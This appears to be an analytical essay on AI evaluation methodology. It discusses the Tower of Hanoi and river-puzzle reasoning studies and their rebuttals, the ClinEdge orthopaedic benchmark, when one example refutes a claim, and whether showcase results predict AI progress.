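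Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but above a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. Near that point the models also began to reason less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

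The researchers reported success rates for every size they tested, so this was not cherry-picking in the usual sense. But those rates are weak evidence about reasoning in general, because four puzzles are a narrow sample, as the paper acknowledges. Others drew broader conclusions. TechSpot's *AI flunks logic test* presented the result as a finding about AI. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus considered it very unlikely that models like Claude or o3 would lead to artificial general intelligence, though he conceded that many people also fail with eight disks.

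*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude, identifies a clear mistake in the Apple researchers' river puzzle test. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the researchers included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

Lawsen's objection about output limits was less conclusive. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows for 12 or 13 disks, but the models were failing at eight, where the answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen replied that models cut long answers short before they have to, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were too few trials to estimate a reliable success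 rate.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable river puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks but defended their main finding. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move at around the 40th of 255, long before they could have run out of space. They also mostly failed the river puzzle with three or more pairs, although the three-pair version takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues also argued that writing a program tests something else, because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. That is a fair point, although a program would still meet the needs of a user who wants the puzzle solved.

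Other researchers tested whether output length explains the failure. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to struggle at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks with a 30,000-token limit, which never cut an answer short. Output limits therefore explain little of the failure at eight disks.

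The results were different for the river puzzle. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs was evidently a poor measure of difficulty.

Accuracy can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with probability *q*, and its mistakes are independent, it solves an *n*-disk Tower of Hanoi with probability *q* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which corresponds to a *q* of about 99.3%. With the same *q*, it would solve 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten.

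*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, and again found that accuracy dropped abruptly once the puzzles reached a certain size. The paper's hypothesis was that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt drop would point to shallow pattern matching. But the paper also contains the same formula, which predicts an abrupt drop from rare slips alone.

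Real mistakes are spread less evenly across steps than the formula assumes. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy for the checkers puzzle and examined their errors at each step. The models made almost no errors on most steps, but in large puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Voting among repeated answers did not help on those steps because the models kept making the same mistake. Different models also had trouble with different steps, so the difficulty seems to depend on the model as well as the puzzle.

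Pushkin and Abbé then wrote a harness that asks for one move at a time. Where the answers disagree, it has the model look several moves ahead from neighbouring positions and compares the results. With it, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The models in the Apple study had failed with as few as four on each side, which takes 24 moves. Some of the improvement must come from the harness, since GPT-5.2 never solved the 17-checker puzzle when it had to produce each move in isolation without voting.

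The Apple study measured a real weakness of the models of early 2025, which made too many mistakes when they wrote out long lists of moves by hand. But it was a poor guide to what reasoning models would be able to do, since one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis seventeen months later.

### A medical test made of hard cases

*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, October 2026) tested seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 cases from real medical practice. Most of the cases were orthopaedic, and nearly all included an X-ray or other image. Each system answered each case once. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the 224 answers against what had happened to the patients, and 19 other doctors reviewed the grades. Only 47 answers (21%) passed, and the best two systems passed eight cases each.

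The way the researchers chose the cases explains much of this. They included a case only if it had a feature that experts expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss or a medical history that conflicts with the X-ray. Some multiple-choice questions were harder still because several wrong options were answers AI systems had given to open-ended questions. This makes it less surprising that most systems chose the same wrong option on nine of the 11 multiple-choice questions.

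The set is most useful for finding weaknesses that the systems share. All seven systems failed the same 11 of the 32 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about six such cases. One scenario appears twice among the 11, as a multiple-choice and as an open-ended question, but the excess is still suggestive. The details of the failures are more convincing than the count. On one hip X-ray, for example, all seven systems missed the same second fracture.

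In another case, a 73-year-old woman fell three years after a knee replacement and had a painful, swollen knee. All seven systems failed this case. Most diagnosed a fracture near the implant but disagreed about which bone was broken, and two recommended replacing the implant, although she did not need a new one. None of the systems expressed uncertainty in any case it failed, so a patient would have had no warning, and asking a second AI system might not have helped.

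How often patients would run into such failures depends on how common these cases are. If they make up 1% of a clinic's patients, a failure rate of 79% adds 0.8 percentage points to a system's overall error rate. If they make up 20%, it adds about 16. The 32 cases are compatible with either share, and Sharma and colleagues warn that their failure rates "should never be read as everyday error rates". No doctors took the test, so it is also unclear how far the systems fall short of an ordinary doctor.

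A hospital could find out by taking 1,000 consecutive patients and asking doctors, before they see any AI answers, to mark the cases with the features described in ClinEdge. It could then test a system on random samples of the marked and unmarked cases, and weight the two error rates by how common each group is to estimate its overall error rate.

### When a single example settles the matter

Some claims allow no exceptions, so a single example can refute them. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture refutes the claim that AI cannot produce mathematics worthy of a leading journal, however often the model failed on other problems. Likewise, one wrong answer refutes the claim that a model never makes mistakes. But the example has to match the claim. The programs that Lawsen collected for the Tower of Hanoi show that the models could produce a working method, but not whether they could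 write out 32,767 moves without an error.

One example can also reveal a fault in a test. Once Lawsen pointed out that the river puzzle had no solution for six pairs, the Apple researchers did not need to estimate how many puzzles were unsolvable before correcting the test.

Testers should treat dangerous abilities similarly. Suppose a model succeeds in 0.5% of its attempts to break into a certain kind of company network. An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting in at least once, and will know when it has worked. One real success is therefore a good reason to take precautions, even if the average success rate is low. The testers should still check that the network was set up properly and that nobody gave the model the decisive step.

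It is much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. By the rule of three, 200 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5%, which would be enough for a patient attacker. The testers may also have used a poor harness or too small a budget.

A single example is also enough when a fault must never occur. If a hospital's AI assistant shows one patient's records to another, the hospital should switch off that function without waiting for a random sample of 1,000 conversations. Engineers may even be able to find the cause from the log of that one conversation. But the hospital needs an error rate to check whether the repair worked, and showing that leaks are now very rare would take thousands of conversations.

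This reasoning applies only to harm so serious that even a low rate would be unacceptable. If the assistant misspells a patient's name once, the hospital has also found a fault, but whether it is worth fixing depends on how often it happens.

### Showcases as early signals

Showcases can reveal a new ability earlier than averages can. Suppose a new model can solve 1% of very hard problems and its predecessor could solve none. On a benchmark of 48 such problems, the new model has a 62% chance of scoring zero, just like the old one. A laboratory that tries the model on 4,000 such problems will probably find about 40 solutions, which are evidence of the improvement even if the benchmark score has not changed.

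Something similar happened in 2026. In February, OpenAI solved about half of the First Proof problems, but the result was hard to interpret because staff had helped the model. In June, a public model solved five of ten new problems under much stricter conditions. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May likewise came several months before OpenAI released 722 papers.

These showcases turned out to be good predictors, but misleading ones are easy to forget. Google's Gemini video of December 2023 would have been a poor guide to what users could do with the model when it came out. A fair test of showcases as predictors has to include such cases.

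Forecasting records provide some indirect evidence. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

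One would expect that pattern if early successes are informative, since company leaders see them first. But leaders also see internal test averages and spending plans, which could explain their accuracy equally well. They also have commercial reasons to be optimistic. Because progress was fast over these eighteen months, a group that always predicts rapid progress would have done well, so the leaders' accuracy may reflect habitual optimism rather than good judgement.

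Some of the predictions also had little to do with showcases such as published proofs. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

FrontierMath is a more relevant case. Todd was more optimistic than most, but predicted a score of only 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference. But even if every faulty answer had counted against the models, 94% on the corrected version would have been about 55% on the old one, still far above Todd's prediction.

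To test the value of showcases directly, researchers would need to list them as they appeared. For each one, forecasters would predict when an ordinary user would be able to get the same result in, say, nine attempts out of ten. The researchers could then compare these predictions with what happened, and with predictions by people who had seen only the benchmark averages.
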